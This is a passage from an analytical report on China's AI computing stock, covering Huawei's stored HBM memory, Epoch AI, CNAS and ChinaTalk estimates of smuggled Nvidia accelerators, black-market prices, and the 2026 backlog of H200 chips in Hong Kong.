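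Chinese diplomacy fits this conclusion. In 2025 Beijing asked Washington to ease the HBM controls as part of a trade deal, according to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce. It had no reason to use bargaining power on memory if Chinese companies had plenty. Patel and colleagues point out that Beijing did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. That omission is weaker evidence than the request, because Beijing may have expected a refusal.

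### Teardowns and Huawei's own estimate

Laboratories can open a chip to identify where its parts came from. The Canadian firm TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the firm found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies the memory as HBM2E, the type Reuters' sources had described a year earlier.

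TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer product, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. This supports the idea that Huawei was drawing on old stock. The SK Hynix memory also fits the estimate that a minority of the stacks came from suppliers other than Samsung. But a handful of samples can confirm only where the parts came from, not whether Huawei had 3 million stacks or 13 million.

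Industry sources told Allen of CSIS in early 2025 that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a full year of the production it expected internally. Making the 805,000 units that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2025 would take about 5.8 million stacks, or 7.8 million with packaging losses of 25%. If Huawei planned to make that many units, the sources' account implies a stockpile of at least 7.8 million stacks, which is compatible with the 10.4 million that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei. The sources are anonymous and gave no number of chips, so their account can't confirm Epoch AI's figure.

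### What remained by late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stored HBM for 280,000 910C chips. It subtracts about 7.6 million stacks from Huawei's 10.4 million to account for the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made from late 2024 to the end of 2025, assuming a packaging yield of 80%. Memory that reached Huawei illegally during 2025 would have left Huawei with enough stored stacks for another 150,000 chips, raising the total to 430,000, but Epoch AI calls that part of the estimate speculative.

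SemiAnalysis had expected the stock to run out sooner, and the two estimates differ mainly in which chips' memory they subtract from it. Epoch AI does not subtract the memory used in most of the chips made in 2024, because it assumes Huawei bought that memory before the stockpile. If the 13 million stacks include that earlier memory, little or nothing was left by the start of 2026.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 shows how far Huawei had already moved to other kinds of memory.

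| Ascend chip | Forecast for 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make in volume |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stored before 2025, including stacks saved by smuggling |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The shortage did not stop Huawei from making nearly twice as many chips as in 2025, 1.5 million in total, but it changed which chips the company made. The 950PR holds as much data as the 910C but delivers it at half the speed. It is therefore best suited to processing a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation for each piece of data, and less suited to generating the answer word by word. The 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in the same year.

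Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei uses up the stored memory during 2026, since no outsider has counted the stock. If Huawei built the 430,000 910Cs at an even pace, it had enough memory left at the start of December for about 36,000 more. Huawei may have kept some for repairs or favoured customers, but it has little reason to save HBM2E for its next products, because it does not fit the design of the 950DT.

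Grunewald and Akula expect China to make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators. (They call the units dies, but their conversion to accelerators works only if they mean complete stacks.) Their forecast is more than three times that of SemiAnalysis, and later evidence favours the lower figure. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35% of CXMT's memory dies for HBM work and that 70% of the stacks made from good dies survive assembly, which gives an overall yield of about 25%.

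### Whether self-sufficiency requires a belief in transformative AI

An HBM stack is useful only once it is built into an accelerator, and foreign companies could already supply finished accelerators with memory inside. A company that stores HBM separately therefore expects to design its own accelerator or buy one from a Chinese designer. Baidu, for example, had ordered Nvidia's chips in 2023 and also develops its own. Buying HBM protected it against losing access to Nvidia's chips altogether, while a stock of H20s could do so for only a few years.

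Huawei has a clear commercial motive to stockpile memory, because it can't sell accelerators without it. It expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Dividing the 2025 revenue by 805,000 units gives about $9,300 per unit. The eight memory stacks in a 910C cost about $1,900 at $240 apiece.

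Buying memory early made sense for Huawei even if it thought a ban was unlikely. Suppose the memory for each chip cost $1,900, and Huawei lost $3,000 in profit on each chip it couldn't build for lack of memory. Even if the memory became worthless without a ban, Huawei should have bought early if it put the chance of a ban above 1,900/4,900, or 39%. In practice, it would have used the memory in later production. If that delay cost it a fifth of the memory's price, the threshold falls to about 11%. By August 2024, the press was reporting that a control was weeks away.

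The size of the stockpile is also consistent with a hedge. After accounting for packaging losses, Huawei's 10.4 million memory stacks would cover about 16 months of production at the 2025 rate. In 2020, Huawei had stored up to two years' supply of American chips for phones and network equipment, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

The government's interest in self-sufficiency is also older than the current AI boom. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its December 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry for decades, and linked this aim to China's military modernisation. According to CSIS, Huawei was preparing in 2020 to profit from an order that government agencies and many state-owned companies replace all foreign technology within three years. It planned to have TSMC make an AI chip for that market, two years before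 ChatGPT was released. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028. That goal covers ordinary chips for cars and phones as well as AI chips.

Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, also bought American tools for etching, deposition and inspection in case of future controls, but never used some of them because they had too few customers. CSIS's source described the strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can". SiEn and Pensun sold the tools to SMIC, which completed the purchase in early 2025. Some foreign equipment was therefore idle, although ASML's finance chief may have been right that his company's machines were all in factories.

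This evidence is compatible with the Chinese government expecting transformative AI on a long timeline. A government with that belief would use foreign parts to keep Huawei's customers and software developers until Chinese memory was ready, but so would a government that only wanted protection from sanctions.

Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, or 2%. Ordinary memory earned it higher margins and yielded more than three times as much capacity per wafer. CXMT's plan for the 29.5 billion yuan it hoped to raise on the stock market does not mention HBM, even though state-backed investors own over 30% of the company and Huawei was running short of HBM. If the Chinese government had expected transformative AI within a few years, it would probably have pressed CXMT to accept lower profits to make China more self-sufficient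 in AI chips.

CXMT's technical problems weaken this inference. Three quarters of its HBM was failing, so it may have had to improve the process before using more wafers was worthwhile. It also had reason not to draw attention to its HBM while American officials were considering sanctions. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to help raise HBM production to about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, which would be about a fifth of CXMT's capacity. That schedule suits a state that wants its own AI chips by the end of the decade and is willing to wait for them.

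## Estimates of smuggled accelerators

Chinese buyers also obtained accelerators that the United States had already banned from export to China, such as Nvidia's H100. Most of these chips arrived through diversion, in which someone buys them legally in another country and then sends them to a buyer who is barred from having them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the computing power of all of China's legally imported H20s. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which makes smuggling the most uncertain part of any count of accelerators in China.

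### How the estimates grew

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* that the number of banned chips reaching China that year would be in the hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands. There was little evidence beyond reports of underground markets in Shenzhen and a video of a person who seemed to have four H100s. Smuggling offered little advantage then, because Chinese companies could still import the A800 and H800 legally. CNAS expected smuggling to grow as the performance gap between the best chips and the legal ones widened, and thought a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

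CNAS's next estimate, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was far higher, with a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. By then six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. CNAS also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

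CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate a total from this evidence. The researchers chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies abroad and the size of their orders. A computer then drew a random value from each range, calculated the total, and repeated this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. For 2024, the interval ran from about 17,000 to almost 800,000 chips.

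*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. It treats each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's 2024 estimate as one H100 and adds 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. The 2025 figure was 240,000 until American prosecutors announced a single large case against employees of the server maker Supermicro.

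| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | Total in H100-equivalents | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 216,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 54% higher in total computing speed. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. A Blackwell B200 is about two and a half times as fast as a Hopper H100, so estimates of total computing speed depend on the assumed mix of models as well as the number of chips.

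The three estimates share much of their evidence, so they don't independently confirm each other. ChinaTalk starts from CNAS's number, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's model.

### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI used two methods and combined the results. The first starts with a list of diversion cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The list covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and leaves out attempts known to have failed. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power.

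In the larger case, the US Justice Department alleges that several Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to an intermediary company, which sent servers on to China. The indictment explicitly states that only $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that the intermediary could not have stored or used everything it bought and that most of its servers went to China. Epoch AI counts the case as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, before any discount.

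The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the difference of 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents, as possibly smuggled. An inventory gap is weaker evidence than an indictment, because the missing chips could be in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. Megaspeed also rents chips to Chinese companies, so some of the missing chips may serve Chinese customers without having entered China.

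Epoch AI then adjusts the list in three steps.

1. It discounts individual cases. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did.
2. It multiplies the total by about 80%, because some reports will be false or exaggerated.
3. It divides by the share of all smuggling that it thinks has become public, with a median of 25%.

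A rough version of the calculation uses three quarters of the Supermicro chips (106,000 H100-equivalents), half of Megaspeed's (55,000) and all of the smaller cases (30,000):

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can produce almost all of that range. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80%. At 10%, the rough calculation gives 1.5 million, and at 80% it gives 190,000. (A note to the estimate puts the upper limit at 60%, which would raise the low result to about 250,000.)

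Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than those for some other kinds of illegal trade because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments.

The detection rate could be even higher, because large schemes leave more traces than small ones. Investigators who find only one smuggler in ten could still have found most of the chips. But the US government had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary long before the case became public, and other large investigations may still be secret.

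Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies the effect of each large case on the estimate. In the rough calculation, the Supermicro case contributes 106,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 340,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of the total. But a newly discovered case is also a reason to think that authorities detect a larger share of smuggling than previously assumed, so adding the case while leaving the rate at 25% raises the estimate too much.

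### Multiplying sellers by their volume

Epoch AI's second method counts chips at the point of sale in China. Selling restricted accelerators is legal there, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found almost 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

For 2024 Epoch AI followed CNAS and assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each with sales of between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Because the ranges are so wide, their natural midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together. This gives about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each. Epoch AI also assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that the final users arrange the rest themselves. The calculation for 2024 is then

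75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 145,000 chips.

The number of sellers is the closest to an observed figure, since two newspapers counted them separately and got similar results. The volume per seller is mostly judgement. Reporters heard of dealers who moved dozens of chips a month, of customers who ordered 200 or 300 at a time and of one order for 2,000, but nobody has seen a representative set of accounts. Varying the volume per seller across its range changes the estimated total for 2024 from about 19,000 chips to 1.1 million, while varying the number of sellers changes it only from 74,000 to 293,000.

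The 82% is also a judgement, with a 90% interval from 57% to 96%. Epoch AI based it on the fact that all known diversion cases went through middlemen. That is weak support, because a company that smuggles chips for its own use has no need to advertise and is harder for journalists to find.

The method can count a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another. Some chips also leave China again. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that a Shenzhen vendor said in November 2026 that he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Both problems would make the estimate too high.

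For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July, when Washington had banned the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China during those months, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of them. For both years together, the method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

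Epoch AI's final figure of 660,000 is closer to this result than to the 530,000 from the diversion cases, although Epoch AI gave the diversion cases more weight. This is because it averaged random draws from the two simulations, and both include a few very high results. For example, if two methods each give 100, 200 or 900 with equal probability, each has a median of 200, but averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results with a median of 500.

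Averaging the two simulations also narrows the range, because a draw that is too high in one is often offset by a lower draw in the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Some of the same chips appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Customs records and seizures

Smuggling estimates can be checked against trade statistics, which don't depend on a detection rate. Each shipment should appear as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. Juniewicz compared these records for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

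The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, since the exporter has a reason to hide the shipment from the Malaysian authorities, while the importer can declare it openly in China. At about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the value in the Supermicro case, the gap corresponds to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. If the servers all held H100s at $25,000 each, it would be about 130,000. Either number would be a large part of Epoch AI's total, from Malaysia's trade alone.

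But two countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. China generally records imports by country of origin, so if a company assembles a server in Malaysia and ships it through Singapore, China may count an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts an export to Singapore. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, which export values don't. The customs category also covers servers without restricted chips. The gap may include some of the chips missing from Megaspeed, which had data centres in Malaysia, so adding it to Epoch AI's list of cases could count those chips twice.

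Individual shipments are easier to establish, but the documented ones add up to very little. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian trade. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It considers its figures almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips named in the available documents.

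Malaysia began requiring permits to ship American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. Its customs service seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that it intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million, in the autumn. In both cases the senders had falsely described the goods. If smugglers were moving $1.6 billion of servers a year through Malaysia, as the trade gap might suggest, the two seizures together would equal about a week's traffic.

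### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of it, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Liu's *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that in October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom. Nvidia responded that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

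Epoch AI's list includes a plea deal covering 1,776 chips that probably reached China, so Huang is wrong that there is no evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so it is fair to call smuggling a drop in the bucket for Nvidia as a business. But it is also about a third of the capacity inside China, which the export controls are meant to limit.

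SemiAnalysis rejected the denials on 4 December 2026 in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which said that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is almost 1.1 million H100s. If the chips were all B200s at 2 kilowatts each, it would be 750,000, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Both figures are above Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis was writing almost a year after the end of the period Epoch AI covered.

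Grunewald reports that Nvidia opened an investigation into Huang in November 2026 after he admitted to an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive, whom the US government suspects of spying for China. He was back in his post by early December. The affair is a reason to give his denials less weight, but it isn't evidence of where Megaspeed's missing chips went.

### China's total computing stock

ChinaTalk added smuggled chips to every other source of computing power it could identify, up to about the end of 2025.

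| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Almost half of the legal imports are H20s. The rest are mostly H800s, A800s and the A100s that China bought before the first ban. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the chips from Chinese companies, and many of its accelerators contain dies from TSMC.

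The last and largest source is accelerators that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia. American rules generally allowed this until Washington moved to restrict it in November 2026. ChinaTalk considers its estimate for this source the least certain of its four. The estimate may also overlap with the one for smuggled chips, because a chip that disappeared from a cloud company's inventory may still be running abroad for a Chinese customer.

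By ChinaTalk's count, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented chips, or 9% of a world total of roughly 20 million. The next table varies only the smuggling estimate and keeps ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Chinese chips, which total 1.36 million.

| Smuggling estimate used | Total inside China | Smuggled share of that total | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
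| Epoch AI, low end: 290,000 | 1.65 million | 18% | 8% |
| ChinaTalk: 452,000 | 1.82 million | 25% | 9% |
| Epoch AI, median: 660,000 | 2.02 million | 33% | 10% |
| Epoch AI, high end: 1.6 million | 2.96 million | 54% | 15% |

Smuggling therefore greatly affects how many foreign chips China seems to own, but it has less effect on China's share of the world's capacity, which would have been less than a sixth even at the high end of the estimates.

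Other methods give similar results. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips. ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude, so the close match is partly luck. A reader of the article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, as Chinese computing statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

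Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, based on customs records and Chinese production, that about 10% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are slower on average.

Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 every year, so any fixed stock of chips quickly becomes a smaller share of the total. At that rate, the 660,000 H100-equivalents that made up 3% of world capacity at the end of 2025 would make up about 1% a year later.

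### What smuggling changes about the buyers' motives

Legal imports understate Chinese companies' demand for training chips. The H20s they imported in 2024, which are mainly useful for inference, amount to about 165,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in another 159,000 H100-equivalents that year, mostly H100s and H200s, which are strong training chips. According to CNAS, only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 used Chinese chips for training.

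However, companies may want to train large models for ordinary business reasons, and the timing of the smuggling looks like a response to shortages. Smuggling seems to have been small in 2023, when the A800 and H800 were mostly still legal, and it grew in 2024 after Washington banned them. It was heavy during the H20 ban of 2025, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted that ban in July. This suggests that buyers needed chips for current use and accepted a legal substitute as soon as one was available.

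Buying after a ban is also not stockpiling in the usual sense, because the buyer is no longer anticipating the ban, though some buyers may still hurry to smuggle chips in before enforcement becomes stricter. Stan reports that thousands of B300s went on sale after the November 2026 US rule on remote access, and that the company GPU Mart credited the rule with a surge in sales. The rule threatened the supply of rented chips, so customers who had relied on foreign data centres had a new reason to own chips in China.

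The possibility of smuggling also weakens the motive to stockpile before a ban. If a company could buy a banned chip from a smuggler for $12,000 above the normal price, the saving from already having the chip (s in the decision rule) can't be more than $12,000, however valuable the chip is to the company. The firm that expected transformative AI had an s of $80,000 and a threshold of 3.6%. With s limited to $12,000 and the same h of $3,000, its threshold rises to 3,000/15,000, or 20%. The hedging firm's threshold stays at 27%. So when smuggled chips are easy to get, the two firms behave almost identically before a ban, and an early purchase is even weaker evidence of what either believes.

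Smuggling works less well for large buyers. A buyer who wants 100,000 chips for one data centre may not find them on the unofficial market, and Nvidia doesn't service smuggled equipment. A large company with American customers or shareholders also risks sanctions. Such a company still has good reason to buy early and legally, which may be why the biggest internet companies placed such large H20 orders.

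The known cases provide little evidence about the Chinese state. CNAS judged in 2023 that independent entrepreneurs did most of the smuggling, and the diversion cases on Epoch AI's list all ran through private middlemen looking for a profit. A middleman with a customer has reason to smuggle chips whatever he believes about AI. The customers are harder to identify, but most of the universities and institutes that C4ADS identified have ties to the government and the defence industry. However, 56 chips would fill seven ordinary servers, which a university could easily use for research, and Lava's 32 would fill four. A state programme to prepare for transformative AI would need tens of thousands of chips, and could have bought them through the same middlemen without leaving more evidence than these cases did.

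Beijing's failure to stop the trade is also weak evidence of what it expects from AI, because China has no duty to enforce American law and benefits from the chips whatever its expectations.

### Prices on the unofficial market

Prices may be better evidence of the buyers' beliefs than volumes are. Epoch AI collected prices for several large orders from press investigations. Prices for 2026 come from TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which relays Financial Times interviews with Chinese chip dealers, and from two Tom's Hardware reports, James's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

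| Date | Goods | Reported price | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2,000 chips | $103 million | About twice the manufacturer's price | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | Servers with 2,400 H100s | $120 million | $50,000 per chip | CNAS |
| 2024 or 2025 | 4,800 chips | $230 million | About 1.3 times the manufacturer's price | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | Near the American price | TechNews |
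| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | More than twice the price in December | TechNews |
| June 2026 | Five-year-old A100 server | Up to $82,000 | Three times its earlier price | James |
| November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 times the American price | Ferreira |

The comparison for December 2025 is an inference. If $3.4 million was five to six times the American price in November 2026, the American price was between $570,000 and $680,000. American prices may have been lower a year earlier, in which case Chinese buyers were paying a moderate premium.

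In the earlier orders, buyers paid $10,000 to $27,000 per chip above the manufacturer's price. A cloud company that rents out an H100 continuously at an assumed $2 an hour takes in about $17,500 a year, so the premium equals seven months to a year and a half of rent, before costs. That is expensive, but a company with ordinary customers and no legal way to get an H100 could justify it.

A moderate premium limits how many chips buyers who expected transformative AI could have been trying to get, though it proves little about any single buyer. If Chinese companies had been willing to pay $50,000 above the normal price for several hundred thousand H100s, they would have bid against each other for the roughly 140,000 that smugglers supplied in 2024, and the premium would have risen towards $50,000. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China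 than in the United States, according to an article that CNAS cites. The weak point of the argument is that the richest companies may have stayed out of this market for legal reasons.

In November 2026, an eight-chip B300 server was priced at $3.4 million, or $425,000 per chip, roughly $350,000 above the American price. To recover the full price over four years of constant use, a cloud company would have to charge about $12 per chip per hour before electricity costs, compared with about $2.20 at the American price. By the price test, this would be strong evidence of unusual expectations unless chip rental prices in China had risen as steeply.

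The $3.4 million figure calls for caution because it is the highest asking price, and completed deals may have been much cheaper. Supply had also fallen sharply. James links the rise in June to a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, and US rules in November then threatened access to rented chips as well. A company with paying users and no other source of computing power might pay almost any price for a few servers. A price from late 2026 is also weak evidence of what buyers believed in 2023 or early 2025, when most of them had cheaper legal alternatives and much weaker AI models to judge by.

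The A100 prices are more relevant to the earlier rush. If the server that sold for $82,000 in June 2026 held eight A100s, each was worth about $10,000, roughly what Chinese companies had paid for a new A800 in 2023. A company that bought too many A800s that year and kept them could have got its money back three years later because the controls had made old chips scarce, even without a breakthrough in AI.

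## Nvidia H200 chips held in Hong Kong in 2026

In the earlier waves of buying, Chinese companies rushed to buy chips, memory and chipmaking machines before the United States and its allies stopped the sales. In 2026, the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies, but Beijing let in only a small share of the chips. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while companies that wanted them had ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards.

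Chinese companies' expectations are hard to distinguish from their government's using purchases made before 2026, because the government mostly left the companies alone. In 2026 the two wanted different things, so the companies' orders are evidence of what they expected, and the import limits are evidence of what the government expected.

### Pressure on buyers in 2025

The Chinese government began discouraging H20 purchases soon after the United States allowed sales to resume in July 2025. In August, officials summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other companies, asked why they were buying H20s and raised concerns about information risks, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). They did not order the companies to stop. Four people told Reuters that demand stayed strong because Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, could not supply enough AI chips.

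In September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, went further and told Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The 6000D is made for workstations (powerful desktop computers) but can also run AI models. The Financial Times, which broke the story, first wrote that the order covered all of Nvidia's AI chips. It later removed the word "all", and Bloomberg corrected its own summary, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). It is therefore an exaggeration to say that China banned Nvidia's chips outright that month.

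The prohibition did the companies little harm. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards, but some large firms had already decided against them. Two people told Reuters, in a story published by the South China Morning Post, that the card seemed expensive for what it did at about $7,000. In tests it was slower than the RTX 5090, a banned gaming card that unofficial dealers sold for less than half the price. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were also still waiting to hear about their H20 orders. Beijing's firmest prohibition covered a card that its companies could do without, so it is weak evidence of how much computing power the government was willing to give up.

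### From American approval to the first deliveries

The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent, more than six times as much as an H20. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers in exchange for the US government receiving 25% of each sale.

By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. Each purchase also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May that the company did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

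The first sign of a change came on 8 July, when The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to state how many chips it needed and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that a company also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The officials intended the H200s for training and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

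Six days later Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee that a "very small quantity" of H200s had shipped and called the exports "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That week Reuters reported that his department had approved three more Chinese buyers, including a unit of the telecoms maker ZTE (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). Kessler also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. American reluctance therefore does not explain why so few chips arrived.

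ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before mid-August. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) adds that several other companies were due to receive similar amounts. The Financial Times, which first reported the deliveries, also said Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

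### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to the story, which AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Beijing had not approved any large-volume import. Some chips had still reached the mainland. One person said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months, and three said small quantities had come in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

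Kessler's "trivial" quantity covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. If Reuters and Kessler were both right, nearly all of the 600,000 chips would have arrived between mid-July and early November, at more than 5,000 a day. Nvidia and its partners may have moved them there because Beijing's July signal led them to expect larger approvals.

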